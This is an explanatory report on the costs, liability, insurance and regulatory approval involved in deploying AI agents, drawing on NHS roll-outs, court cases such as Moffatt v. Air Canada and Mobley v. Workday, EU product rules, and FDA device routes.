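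English trusts then tested the tools on local cases, first using old scans and often afterwards in "shadow mode", in which the software processes new scans but nobody acts on the results. Staff could also adjust how readily the tool flagged a scan as abnormal, because flagging too many creates a queue for follow-up CT scans.

An insurer can test an agent more cheaply than a hospital can, because it has thousands of closed claims with known outcomes. It needs roughly 1,500 claims to estimate an error rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point. If carefully re-reading each one costs an illustrative $60, the test costs $90,000, or 6% of the illustrative insurer's $1.5 million set-up cost. A hospital may not know for months whether a scan showed cancer, and finding out requires linking its radiology records to cancer registrations, which not every trust can do.

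Monitoring continues for as long as the agent runs. The Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) reported that many trusts were poorly equipped to measure what the tools were doing. One trust had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt. Upkeep also includes keeping pace with new models. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that 66% of enterprise teams upgraded to a newer model from an existing vendor within a year, so a bank's tests and reviews can go out of date quickly.

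Someone has to coordinate these tasks, and trusts with a dedicated project manager found the process much easier. At other trusts, clinicians or IT staff took on the role alongside their normal duties. The Nuffield Trust interview links this lack of specialists to later launches at some sites.

### What the hospitals spent and gained

Kevin Herbert, the health economist on the evaluation, called implementation costs "quite modest" for a radiology department, but warned that trusts had reported them after the fact and with notable gaps. The missing costs probably include a good deal of staff time, since clinicians and IT staff did project work on top of their jobs. Judging by the recorded figures, a roll-out can cost little and still run a year late, because it depends on a few specialists with limited time. The delay also gave the trusts less time to recoup their spending.

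The benefits were small as well. Herbert found that the tools lowered overall costs and improved health only negligibly. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led a randomised trial of similar tools at five NHS trusts, reports that moving abnormal X-rays to the front of the queue sped up radiologists' reports but did not significantly shorten the time to a cancer diagnosis. The trial did not change the rest of the care pathway.

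The tools' small gains could also explain the slow roll-out. Hospitals had little reason to hurry, and managers might have freed up staff sooner for a much better tool. The evaluation cannot separate this from the effect of slow procedures, because no trust used a better tool under the same procedures. The government has decided that the tools are worth having, and in June 2026 it announced £20 million to bring them to every trust in England by 2029 (*AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*).

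### The computer-vision study

The best-known estimate of how customisation affects automation comes from a 2024 study by Svanberg, Thompson and colleagues at MIT, which Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* summarises. The study covers computer vision (AI that interprets images) and predates most of today's agents.

The researchers identified 414 tasks in a US Department of Labor database of what workers do that computer vision could take over in some way. They surveyed people who do these tasks about how accurate a system would have to be. To estimate what a system of that accuracy would cost, they used scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance changes with the data and computing that go into it. They compared this cost with the wages a firm pays for the task.

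In the paper's example, a small bakery employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each, and checking ingredient quality makes up 6% of their work. A vision system that took over the checking would save the bakery at most about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. A large industrial bakery could spread that cost over many more workers. The size at which the savings cover the cost is the "minimum viable scale", the same idea as the break-even volume for the claims agent.

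"Beyond AI Exposure" concluded that computer vision could technically automate 80% of the tasks it studied, but that automation was worth its cost for only 23% of them, measured by pay. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If vendors served whole industries at competitive prices, however, up to 88% would be worth automating. The obstacle was a large one-off cost that each firm had to pay separately, as homeowners do when they install solar panels.

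The 23% figure is not an estimate for AI agents. Much of the customisation in the study was extra training to make a general model accurate enough for a particular task. A language model can now often take on a new task from written instructions, so the study probably overstates today's customisation cost. The framework also compares the cost of the system with wages, which leaves out permission and liability. Those costs remain, and including them would have made fewer tasks worthwhile.

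Li and colleagues, including Thompson, developed a successor to the first study's economic model, using 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations and a survey of 3,778 experts. Unlike the first study, theirs allows partial automation. They find that a single firm would save money by automating work that accounts for about 11% of pay for these tasks, with most of the saving coming from automating only part of a task. This share is lower than the first study's, but the two models calculate costs differently, so the difference does not mean that automation has become less worthwhile since 2024. Li and colleagues expect the share to be considerably larger once the framework covers language models, but they give no estimate.

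### Cost breakdowns and the 95% claim

Vendors and consultancies publish many charts in which the model is a small slice of an AI project's cost, but some of these charts are not based on any measurement. Costa, who works for the IT services company HCLTech, presents a chart in which choosing a model takes a small share of the effort and integration, governance and changes to the work take most of it. Costa labels the chart illustrative. It reflects experience of leading such projects, which can show what the work consists of but not its share of the cost.

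Costa also models AI projects as passing through six stages, with some dropping out at each, and notes that only a few percent finish. This follows from multiplying the pass rates. If 60% of projects pass each stage, about 5% pass all six. Many other sets of losses would give a similar figure, so matching published failure rates does not confirm that these six stages are the right ones.

Other breakdowns use real data on a narrower question. The venture firm Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, surveyed about 500 US business decision-makers and estimated that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025. Such a survey can show how spending divides between models and applications, but not how many hours a hospital's own staff spend in meetings.

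Academic studies have the same gap. AuntMinnieEurope's *The cost of AI, and finding its breakeven point* describes a review of 31 studies of radiology AI. Nearly all of them found the tools cost-effective, but fewer than half counted the cost of adopting them. Each hospital also has to redo the business case, because hospitals run their care differently. Vendors' charts exaggerate how precisely integration costs are known, while many formal studies leave those costs out.

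The widely repeated claim that 95% of companies' generative-AI pilots produce no measurable profit comes from Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, a report from Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab. Between January and June 2025 they reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. They call the findings preliminary.

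None of these samples is random. Companies choose which projects to disclose, and people who attend industry conferences may differ from those who don't. Even a random sample of 52 organisations would be small, since 5% of 52 is fewer than three. The figures have also changed in retelling. Fortune (2025) reported 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees, and Costa repeats similar numbers.

The definition of success matters more than the sample. Fortune describes the successful 5% as pilots that achieve rapid revenue growth, and the rest as having little or no measurable effect on profit and loss. A pilot that slowly cuts costs fits neither description. "No measurable effect" can also mean that nobody measured the effect. The NHS trusts had trouble producing the data needed to judge their own tools, and a pilot whose effect a company cannot isolate in its accounts would count as a failure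 even if it helped.

Another Fortune (2025) article notes that NANDA also develops protocols for networks of AI agents, so it could benefit if companies decided that their current AI tools were inadequate. The article found no sign that this distorted the results. The claim is still weak evidence about why pilots fail. Costa uses it to argue that deployment, not model quality, is the obstacle, but a low success rate in early 2025 could also mean that the models were too unreliable for the work.

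### When the model is the expensive part

The illustrative insurer pays $0.50 per claim for the model, or 3% of its total cost. Some real firms spend far more on models. In May 2026 Uber's chief technology officer said the company had used up its 2026 AI budget by April, after giving AI coding agents to about 5,000 engineers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that Uber's heaviest users cost $500 to $2,000 each per month. Uber capped spending on these tools at $1,500 per employee per month, so the price of the model limited how much those users could use them.

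The median price per token for a given level of capability fell about fiftyfold a year through 2024, though prices levelled off in 2025 and those of the most advanced models have since risen. Over the same period, firms began using many more tokens. An agent uses roughly seven times as many tokens as a single question to a model. In one large set of US business payment records, average monthly spending on tokens grew thirteenfold in eighteen months.

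Agents use so many tokens because the software around the model resends the whole history of the task each time the agent uses a tool, as Li and colleagues explain in their power-electronics study. Suppose each step of a claim adds 3,000 tokens and input costs $3 per million tokens, a mid-range list price in July 2026. After ten steps, the model has read 3,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 165,000 tokens, which cost about $0.50. After 33 steps, it has read about 1.7 million, which cost about $5. The longer task has just over three times as many steps but costs about ten times as much, not counting the tokens the model writes.

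Vendors offer discounts of up to 90% on input that the model has already read. With the full discount on repeated text, the 33-step claim would cost about $0.77. Two insurers using the same model for the same claims could therefore have very different bills, depending on how well their engineers built the agent. Harder cases also cost more. On the GAIA benchmark, the cost per correct answer was 534% higher for one model and 646% higher for another on the hardest questions than on the easiest.

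If the model cost $5 per claim, the insurer's margin would fall from $9.50 to 20 − 5 − 6 − 4 = $5 per claim, and the break-even volume would rise from about 73,700 to 140,000 claims a year. An insurer with 100,000 claims would lose $200,000 a year instead of gaining $250,000. The model would make up 23% of the total cost, still less than review. Yet its price would keep this insurer from breaking even, because a free model would lower the break-even volume to 70,000 claims.

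In a survey of 500 finance leaders, 79% said their organisation had exceeded its AI budget in the past year. Organisations that rated their own cost management as advanced overran more often than beginners (89% against 69%), and by a wider margin on average (30.9% against 16.1%). *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* suggests that these firms use more AI and still budget for it as they do for servers, whose cost depends on how many they buy. An overrun shows that a firm's forecast was wrong, but its AI budget may still be small beside its spending on integration and staff.

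The large model bills also come from coding agents. A software engineer can use one for hours a day on files the company already controls, and tests can catch many of its mistakes. With few other costs to limit it, use grows until the token bill becomes noticeable. Firms deploying claims or hospital agents face the other costs first. Non-model costs could therefore be holding back agents in regulated work even though spending on coding agents is high, and a regulated firm that got past those costs could then face a large model bill too.

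### Engineers placed with customers

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now place their own engineers with large customers, often under the title "forward-deployed engineer", a role that the data-analysis company Palantir made familiar. They work with the customer's staff to connect a model to the customer's data and software and adapt it to the customer's tasks.

The suppliers in the NHS roll-out did something similar on a smaller scale. Their AI specialists and account managers often attended the planning meetings of networks and trusts, helped with safety documents, and trained the clinicians who would then teach their colleagues. Ramsay and colleagues found that close cooperation between suppliers and local staff was especially important where a supplier had never connected its tool to NHS systems. The supplier knew the tool, but only local staff knew how the trust's image store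 worked or which committee had to approve a change.

A vendor that places engineers with its customers can also take on some of the risk of the set-up cost. Suppose the vendor's engineers do $600,000 of the illustrative insurer's $1.5 million of set-up work, and the vendor charges an extra $2 per claim in return. The insurer's yearly fixed cost falls from $700,000 to $500,000 and its margin per claim from $9.50 to $7.50, so its break-even falls from about 73,700 to 66,700 claims a year. An insurer with 100,000 claims a year gains $250,000 a year either way. One with 70,000 goes from losing $35,000 a year to gaining $25,000, but the vendor recovers only $420,000 of its $600,000 over three years. A vendor that can reuse the work for the next insurer may accept that loss.

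Vendors pay skilled engineers to deploy agents for customers, which suggests that connecting an agent to a large organisation still takes labour for each customer. It doesn't show how much of that labour is integration. An engineer at a bank may spend the morning getting access to an old database and the afternoon finding out why the agent misreads a certain form. A more reliable model would shorten the second task, but even a perfect one would not remove the first. Vendors don't publish how their engineers' hours divide between these two kinds of work, and those figures would be better evidence of the cost of connecting agents than any of the charts in circulation.

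## Who pays when an agent makes a mistake?

A deployer does most of the work of connecting an agent before the agent handles its first real case, but mistakes cost money for as long as the agent runs. Nobody can quote the deployer a price for these mistakes in advance. The deployer still needs an estimate, because expected losses reduce the value of every task.

### From errors to a cost per claim

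The illustrative insurer's expected loss of $4 a claim covers only ordinary errors. Suppose one claim in 100,000 also costs the insurer $2 million, perhaps because the agent rejects a valid claim after a house fire, the adjuster agrees, and a court awards the family damages for bad faith. This adds $20 to the expected loss per claim, forty times the model cost, and the margin drops from $9.50 a claim to −$10.50. On 100,000 claims a year, the insurer goes from gaining $250,000 to losing $1.75 million in an average year, and handling more claims would increase the loss.

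The result is very sensitive to how rare the large error is. These figures, all illustrative, are for 100,000 claims a year.

| Frequency of a $2 million error | Cost per claim | Margin per claim | Yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $0 | $9.50 | +$250,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $2 | $7.50 | +$50,000 |
| 1 in 800,000 | $2.50 | $7 | $0 |
| 1 in 200,000 | $10 | −$0.50 | −$750,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $20 | −$10.50 | −$1,750,000 |

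The insurer cannot afford a test that would show which row it is in. If it tests the agent on n claims and finds no large error, it can be 95% sure only that the large-error rate p is below about 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 800,000 would take 2.4 million claims without a large error, or 24 years of this insurer's business. A year of use may not reveal the rate either. If the rate is one in 100,000, the insurer has a 37% chance of seeing no large error in a year, and in such a year the agent would look profitable.

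The $20 overstates the cost the agent adds if people make the same mistake. Adjusters also reject valid claims, and the insurer already pays for that. If adjusters working alone made the $2 million error once in 150,000 claims, those errors already cost the insurer $13.33 a claim, so the agent adds only $6.67. The margin would then be $2.83 and the break-even volume about 247,000 claims. An agent that made the error less often than adjusters do would reduce the insurer's liability. To make this comparison, the insurer needs to know how often its own staff make such rare errors, which it may never have measured.

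A deployer can also keep the agent away from risky cases. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) proposes handing a decision to a person when the company's records contain few similar situations, when past practice varied a lot, or when the money at stake is large. Its expected cost per case is the sum of the cost of the agent's own decisions, the extra cost of decisions sent to people, and a penalty for each wrong decision the agent makes alone. The paper applies this method to 251,734 purchasing cases from a multinational company. About 1.7% of the next steps in those cases were of a kind that appeared fewer than 50 times in the records, and 12.5% were of a kind that appeared fewer than 1,000 times, so even a large archive gives little evidence about unusual cases.

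The formula applies the same penalty to every error, but an insurer would need to set a far higher one for house fires than for stolen bicycles. Suppose all the $2 million errors come from 5% of claims, and adjusters keep those. The agent handles the other 95,000 and earns $902,500, which leaves a gain of $202,500 after fixed costs. The insurer gives up $47,500 a year and avoids an expected loss of $2 million. Liability would then reduce the number of claims the agent handles without stopping the insurer from using it, as long as the insurer can identify in advance the claims that could lead to these errors.

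### The deployer

The best-known decision on an AI system's mistake concerns the chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Air Canada's policy ruled out applications after the trip, and the airline refused the refund.

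In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot's incorrect reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

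The Air Canada decision is well known but narrow, and other courts do not have to follow it. Rivers found negligence because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so a company that had tested its system thoroughly might have a better defence. Air Canada also claimed that its contract terms protected it but never submitted them, so the decision leaves open whether well-drafted terms would have worked.

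Some legislators have ruled out the airline's argument by statute. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

### The professional who signs

In medicine and law, the person who signs the work is also responsible for it. A patient who sues for malpractice in the United States generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below what a reasonably competent colleague would have given, and that this caused the harm. An AI tool's recommendation doesn't replace that standard, so a doctor can be liable for following a tool's bad advice or for ignoring its good advice.

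Experiments with mock jurors suggest that an AI system's advice affects how they judge the person who receives it. In a 2021 study by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, about 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a drug dose and harmed the patient. When the system had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended something unusual, they were not similarly lenient towards a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

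Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. For a missed brain bleed, 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and 73% did when an AI tool had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it. For a missed lung cancer, the shares were 65% and 79%. When the AI tool had also missed the problem, the share siding with the patient did not differ significantly from the share when no AI was involved.

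Unlike jurors, people who read a short story online hear no expert witnesses and don't deliberate, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. Still, a hospital that installs an AI tool to warn its doctors also creates a record of every warning they dismiss. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to order another scan when the tool is probably wrong, and the hospital pays for the scan.

The rule is simpler for lawyers, who certify when they sign a filing in a US federal court that a reasonable inquiry supports it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and the chatbot's maker paid nothing. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) allows lawyers to use generative AI but leaves them responsible for the result. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task.

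### The vendor

*Mobley v. Workday*, a pending case in a California federal court, may decide when a vendor shares the liability. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications, and Derek Mobley alleges that its AI screening discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability. *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, explains that the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' "agent", in the older legal sense of someone who acts for another, because customers had plausibly delegated to it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. Another law firm, Maynard Nexsen, notes that this brings Workday within the definition of "employer" in the federal discrimination statutes.

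In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants who allege age discrimination join the case as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday, according to Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026). On 10 November Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse the wider classes that the plaintiffs want, which could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) gives 9 March 2027 as the hearing date for both motions. No court has found that the software discriminated.

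Workday argues that its customers made the decisions, since recruiters at each employer chose whom to reject and each customer switches the features on and configures them. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If a future court accepted both this argument and Air Canada's, which blamed the software itself, the injured person would have nobody to sue.

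Government agencies may do less to settle the point. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US employment discrimination law, supported Mobley early in the case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that an executive order has since directed the commission to stop using disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be illegal because its results are unequal, even if nobody intended that. Private plaintiffs can still use it.

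The vendor's legal exposure differs from the deployer's mainly in scale. An employer risks lawsuits from its own applicants, whereas a vendor could be sued by anyone its product screened for any customer. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has decided part of the question by law. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the EU's rules on defective products and counts software as a product. It covers products that companies first sell or put into use from 9 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* made that date a day earlier than in the original text.

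An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. Courts must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. They must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, and it can avoid liability if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. It cannot avoid liability on the grounds that the defect appeared after the sale if a software update under its control caused the defect. An AI vendor that updates its model every few months can therefore be liable for defects that appear well after delivery.

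The directive treats some deployers as manufacturers. These include companies that sell a product under their own brand, develop a product for their own use, or substantially modify a product and then put it into service. A hospital that builds its own triage agent could therefore owe compensation to an injured patient as the agent's manufacturer. A hospital that buys the same agent and leaves it unchanged normally would not have that liability, which gives hospitals a reason to buy agents rather than build them.

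Compensation covers death, physical and psychological injury, damage to private property, loss of private data, and the resulting costs. It doesn't cover a loss of money alone, and businesses cannot claim. Moffatt could not have recovered the overpaid fare under the directive, and a household could not recover an insurance payout that an insurer's agent wrongly denied. The directive therefore matters much more for agents in medicine and transport than for those in banking and insurance.

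In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI liability directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims under national law, including claims for lost money where a country allows them. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, and centre-right members replied that the AI Act was enough. One of the Socialists, Brando Benifei, discusses the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that build, sell and use an AI system in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Until a new law passes, a European who loses money to an agent's mistake has to rely on contract or on national rules about fault.

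### Contracts

Contracts determine how deployers and vendors divide a loss. A warranty is the vendor's promise that the product will perform as described. An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that outsiders bring against the deployer, and several large AI companies offer one for copyright claims over their models' output. A liability cap limits the total the vendor owes, often to one year's fees.

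A cap on the vendor's liability leaves most of a large loss with the deployer. Suppose the illustrative insurer pays its entire $200,000 of yearly upkeep to one vendor, whose contract caps liability at a year's fees. The vendor would then pay at most $200,000 toward a $2 million error. If one such error occurs in every 100,000 claims, the average loss is $20 a claim. The vendor covers at most $2 of that, and the insurer bears at least $18 and still loses money on the average claim.

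The insurer could ask the vendor to accept the whole loss, but the vendor would charge at least $20 a claim to do so. Moving the loss reduces it only if the move gives whoever can prevent the error a reason to prevent it. The vendor can fix a model that misreads a common policy clause, and the insurer can make sure that adjusters handle the house fires. A contract that places every loss with one of them weakens the other's incentive to prevent errors.

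Small vendors may be unable to honor an indemnity of this size. A $2 million indemnity has little value if the vendor has gone bankrupt, as one supplier of chest-scan software to an English hospital trust did. Deployers that care about indemnities will therefore prefer large vendors. Klein and Wieczorek predict that AI agents will help small, specialised firms compete with large ones, but they list the concentration of liability among the factors that could return work to large companies.

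Contracts give companies less protection against claims from people an agent harms. Under the EU directive, a company cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, though it can try to recover the money from others who are liable. Companies have more freedom when the loss is only financial. JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details would bear the losses themselves, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

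The bank also blocks outside agents from logging in to customer accounts. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called them too risky for clients and for the bank (Hong 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). Cheaper models would not change that decision, though a bank may also block agents because it prefers that customers keep using its own app. In August, Scalable Capital, a German bank, began letting customers connect ChatGPT, Claude or Grok to place trades. Customers must approve each trade, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money. Those limits keep the largest possible loss small, much as the claims insurer does by leaving house fires to adjusters.

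### Why a shared model worries insurers

A deployer that cannot pass a rare loss to its vendor can try to insure against it. Insurance works by pooling losses that happen to different customers at different times. Suppose an underwriter covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% annual chance of a $2 million loss. It expects ten losses a year, totaling $20 million. If the losses are independent, a year with more than 20 will occur only about once in 600 years, so $40 million is nearly always enough to cover a year's losses.

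Now suppose that all 1,000 deployers use one model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update makes every one of them fail. The expected loss is still $20 million a year, but a year with a faulty update costs $2 billion, and the underwriter must have that money available every year. If keeping capital available costs 8% a year, the capital beyond expected losses costs about $1,600 per customer when failures are independent and $158,000 when all the deployers fail at once, though each customer's expected loss is $20,000 in both cases. The numbers are invented, but they show how a premium can reach several times the expected loss without the underwriter making an unusual profit.

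An executive at the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that insurers could handle a $400 million loss at one company, but not an agent failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. Cybercrime already causes multiple losses at once on a smaller scale. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance note on a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly breached at least 27 organisations.

Real deployments fall between two extremes, one where each error stays within a single company and one where it reaches every user of a model. Insurers that use the same model write different instructions, connect it to different systems and check its work differently, so many errors will affect only one insurer. Workday makes a similar point in its own defence, since an error that depends on each customer's settings is harder to treat as one case. But most large companies use the same few model families, and underwriters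 have little history for estimating how often a fault in one family would affect all its users.

### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Insurers have begun to remove AI from ordinary business policies. Since January 2026, ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies (Recamara, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*). By September, thousands of policies carried the exclusion (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the wording.

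General liability policies mainly pay for injuries, damaged property and harms such as defamation. A wrongly denied claim usually falls under errors-and-omissions cover, which pays for financial losses from professional mistakes. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, finds that exclusions are spreading through those policies too.

Many insurance policies still do not mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report which found that most insurers had left open whether AI is covered, so deployers may find out only by disputing a claim. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects exclusions to cause disputes too. Policies often exclude losses "arising out of" something, and American courts tend to read those words broadly. If an adjuster relies on an agent's summary and wrongly denies a claim, the underwriter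 could argue that the loss arose out of AI even though a person made the decision. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warning that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it gains from narrower exclusions.

Other companies sell the coverage that these policies exclude. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, has insured AI vendors' performance promises since 2018. It examines test data, estimates how likely the system is to miss the promised accuracy, and pays if the system does. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling AI liability policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025. It assesses a model first and pays when the model performs worse than that assessment predicted, for example if a chatbot's share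 of correct answers drops from 95% to 85%.

This kind of cover protects against an agent that gets worse, but not against one rare disaster. The illustrative agent could keep its ordinary error rate at the promised 1% and still make the $2 million error. A deployer worried about that error needs a policy that pays for the harm itself.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up that launched in 2025, offers something closer to this, with up to $50 million of cover for losses that agents cause. It first certifies the agent against its own standard, AIUC-1, which combines an audit of the company's controls with tests that try to make the agent misbehave. There is a precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s with funding from insurers. A start-up that writes the standard and also sells the insurance has a reason to certify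 customers too easily, although the underwriters behind its policies lose money if it does.

If certification cost the illustrative insurer $100,000 a year, it would add $1 per claim at 100,000 claims a year and $5 at 20,000. When the vendor holds the certificate, all its customers share the cost, but the tests cover the vendor's product, not how each customer uses it.

### Is liability the true marginal cost?

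Some argue that as computation gets cheaper, liability becomes most of an agent's marginal cost, which is the cost of one more task. The illustrative insurer's figures support this view only if they include the rare $2 million error. With that error included, one more claim costs $30.50, of which $24 is liability and $0.50 is the model. Without it, one more claim costs $10.50, and the largest item is the $6 review. The argument therefore depends on how often a rare loss occurs, which no single deployer can measure.

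Insurance can help measure how often agents make large errors. An insurer with 100,000 claims a year would see about one large error annually. An underwriter covering 30 such insurers would see about 30, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a third. It could then charge careful deployers less and tell the others what to fix. But models change quickly, so one year's losses may be a poor guide to losses from the next year's version.

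Pricing a risk doesn't remove it. If the true error rate is one in 100,000, the underwriter has to charge at least $20 a claim. If it pays out 60 cents of each premium dollar, it charges $33. No insurance market could make that agent profitable. Insurance speeds up deployment when firms fear a larger loss than the evidence supports, when one bad year would ruin a small firm, or when the underwriter's tests lead to fewer errors.

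Cyber insurance shows how such a market can develop. After a wave of ransomware attacks, American prices more than doubled in the year to the end of 2021, according to Marsh, and insurers began to insist on measures such as multi-factor authentication. Prices later fell, but in 2023 Lloyd's required its underwriters to exclude catastrophic state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. Insurers had learned to price ordinary losses but still refused to cover those that could hit all their customers at once. If insurance for agents develops the same way, deployers will be able to insure against their own agents' mistakes sooner than against a fault in a model that their competitors also use.

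Liability can also become a reason to deploy. Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from the reinsurer Swiss Re and the driverless-taxi company Waymo, compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers. Waymo's cars had 9 property damage claims and 2 injury claims, while human drivers would have been expected to have about 78 and 26. Waymo has an interest in the result, but Swiss Re's business is pricing this kind of risk, and the gap is too wide to be chance. The comparison was possible because insurers have counted drivers' accidents for decades. An insurer would need an equally good count of its claims adjusters' mistakes before it could show that an agent makes fewer.

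## What permission does an agent need before it may act?

A good accident record helps an agent with insurers, but public authorities decide whether it may act. Under prior approval, a company must satisfy an authority before anyone uses its product. This applies to makers of medical devices and driverless cars. Under supervision, a firm that already holds a licence can start using an agent when it chooses, and examiners may question the firm afterwards. Banks and insurers are mostly in this position. Reserved acts are tasks that the law allows only licensed people to perform, such as prescribing a drug or representing someone in court.

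Spending more money helps with prior approval, because it pays for better evidence, and with supervision, because it pays for records. It does not help with reserved acts. Even if the model is free, a licensed person has to take the final step in every case until a legislature changes the law or a regulator agrees not to enforce it.

The illustrative claims agent works mainly under supervision, because insurers don't normally need a regulator's approval for software that proposes payments on household claims. In health insurance, the state laws on denials would make the final decision a reserved act.

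### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises most medical devices before companies can sell them, and the law counts software as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy for drug and device companies, counts more than 1,500 authorised AI devices, of which the earliest is a pathology tool from 1995. Companies apply by one of three routes.

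| Route | What the company must show | Standard fee | FDA's target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market | $26,067 | 90 days |
| De Novo | A new kind of device with low or moderate risk is safe and effective | $173,782 | 150 days |
| Premarket approval | A high-risk device is safe and effective, usually through clinical trials | $579,272 | 180 days, or 320 with an expert panel |

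The fees are for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, and small companies paid about a quarter as much. The targets don't count the time a company spends answering the FDA's questions, so an application usually takes longer than its target.

Almost every AI device goes through 510(k), the cheapest route to FDA authorisation. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), from a consultancy that works on such applications, counts 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised from April to June 2026, 84 of them by 510(k). For a tool that marks suspicious areas on a scan, the evidence is often a test on stored scans with known diagnoses, and the company doesn't usually have to show that patients did better. IntuitionLabs describes a persistent gap between the rising number of devices and the depth of the clinical evidence for them.

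The FDA has asked for more when a device acts without a doctor. In 2018 it authorised LumineticsCore, then called IDx-DR, the first AI system to make a diagnosis on its own. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Its maker used the De Novo route and ran a trial with 900 patients at ten primary-care sites.

According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced in June 2026 that it had obtained the first FDA clearance for a device whose language models talk to patients. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) dates the decision to 23 December 2025, based on the FDA's database. UpDoc had applied earlier that year, so the review took less than twelve months.

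The clearance is narrow. UpDoc helps adults manage insulin, and a doctor has to prescribe it. IntuitionLabs explains that the device has two parts. In one, a language model talks to the patient and records blood sugar, meals, symptoms and whether the patient took the medicine. The other sets the dose by following a physician's instructions. This division probably helped UpDoc use the 510(k) route, since a device that follows a doctor's instructions resembles older products more than one that chooses a treatment does. McGuireWoods notes that users of such a device still have to obey state laws on who may practise medicine.

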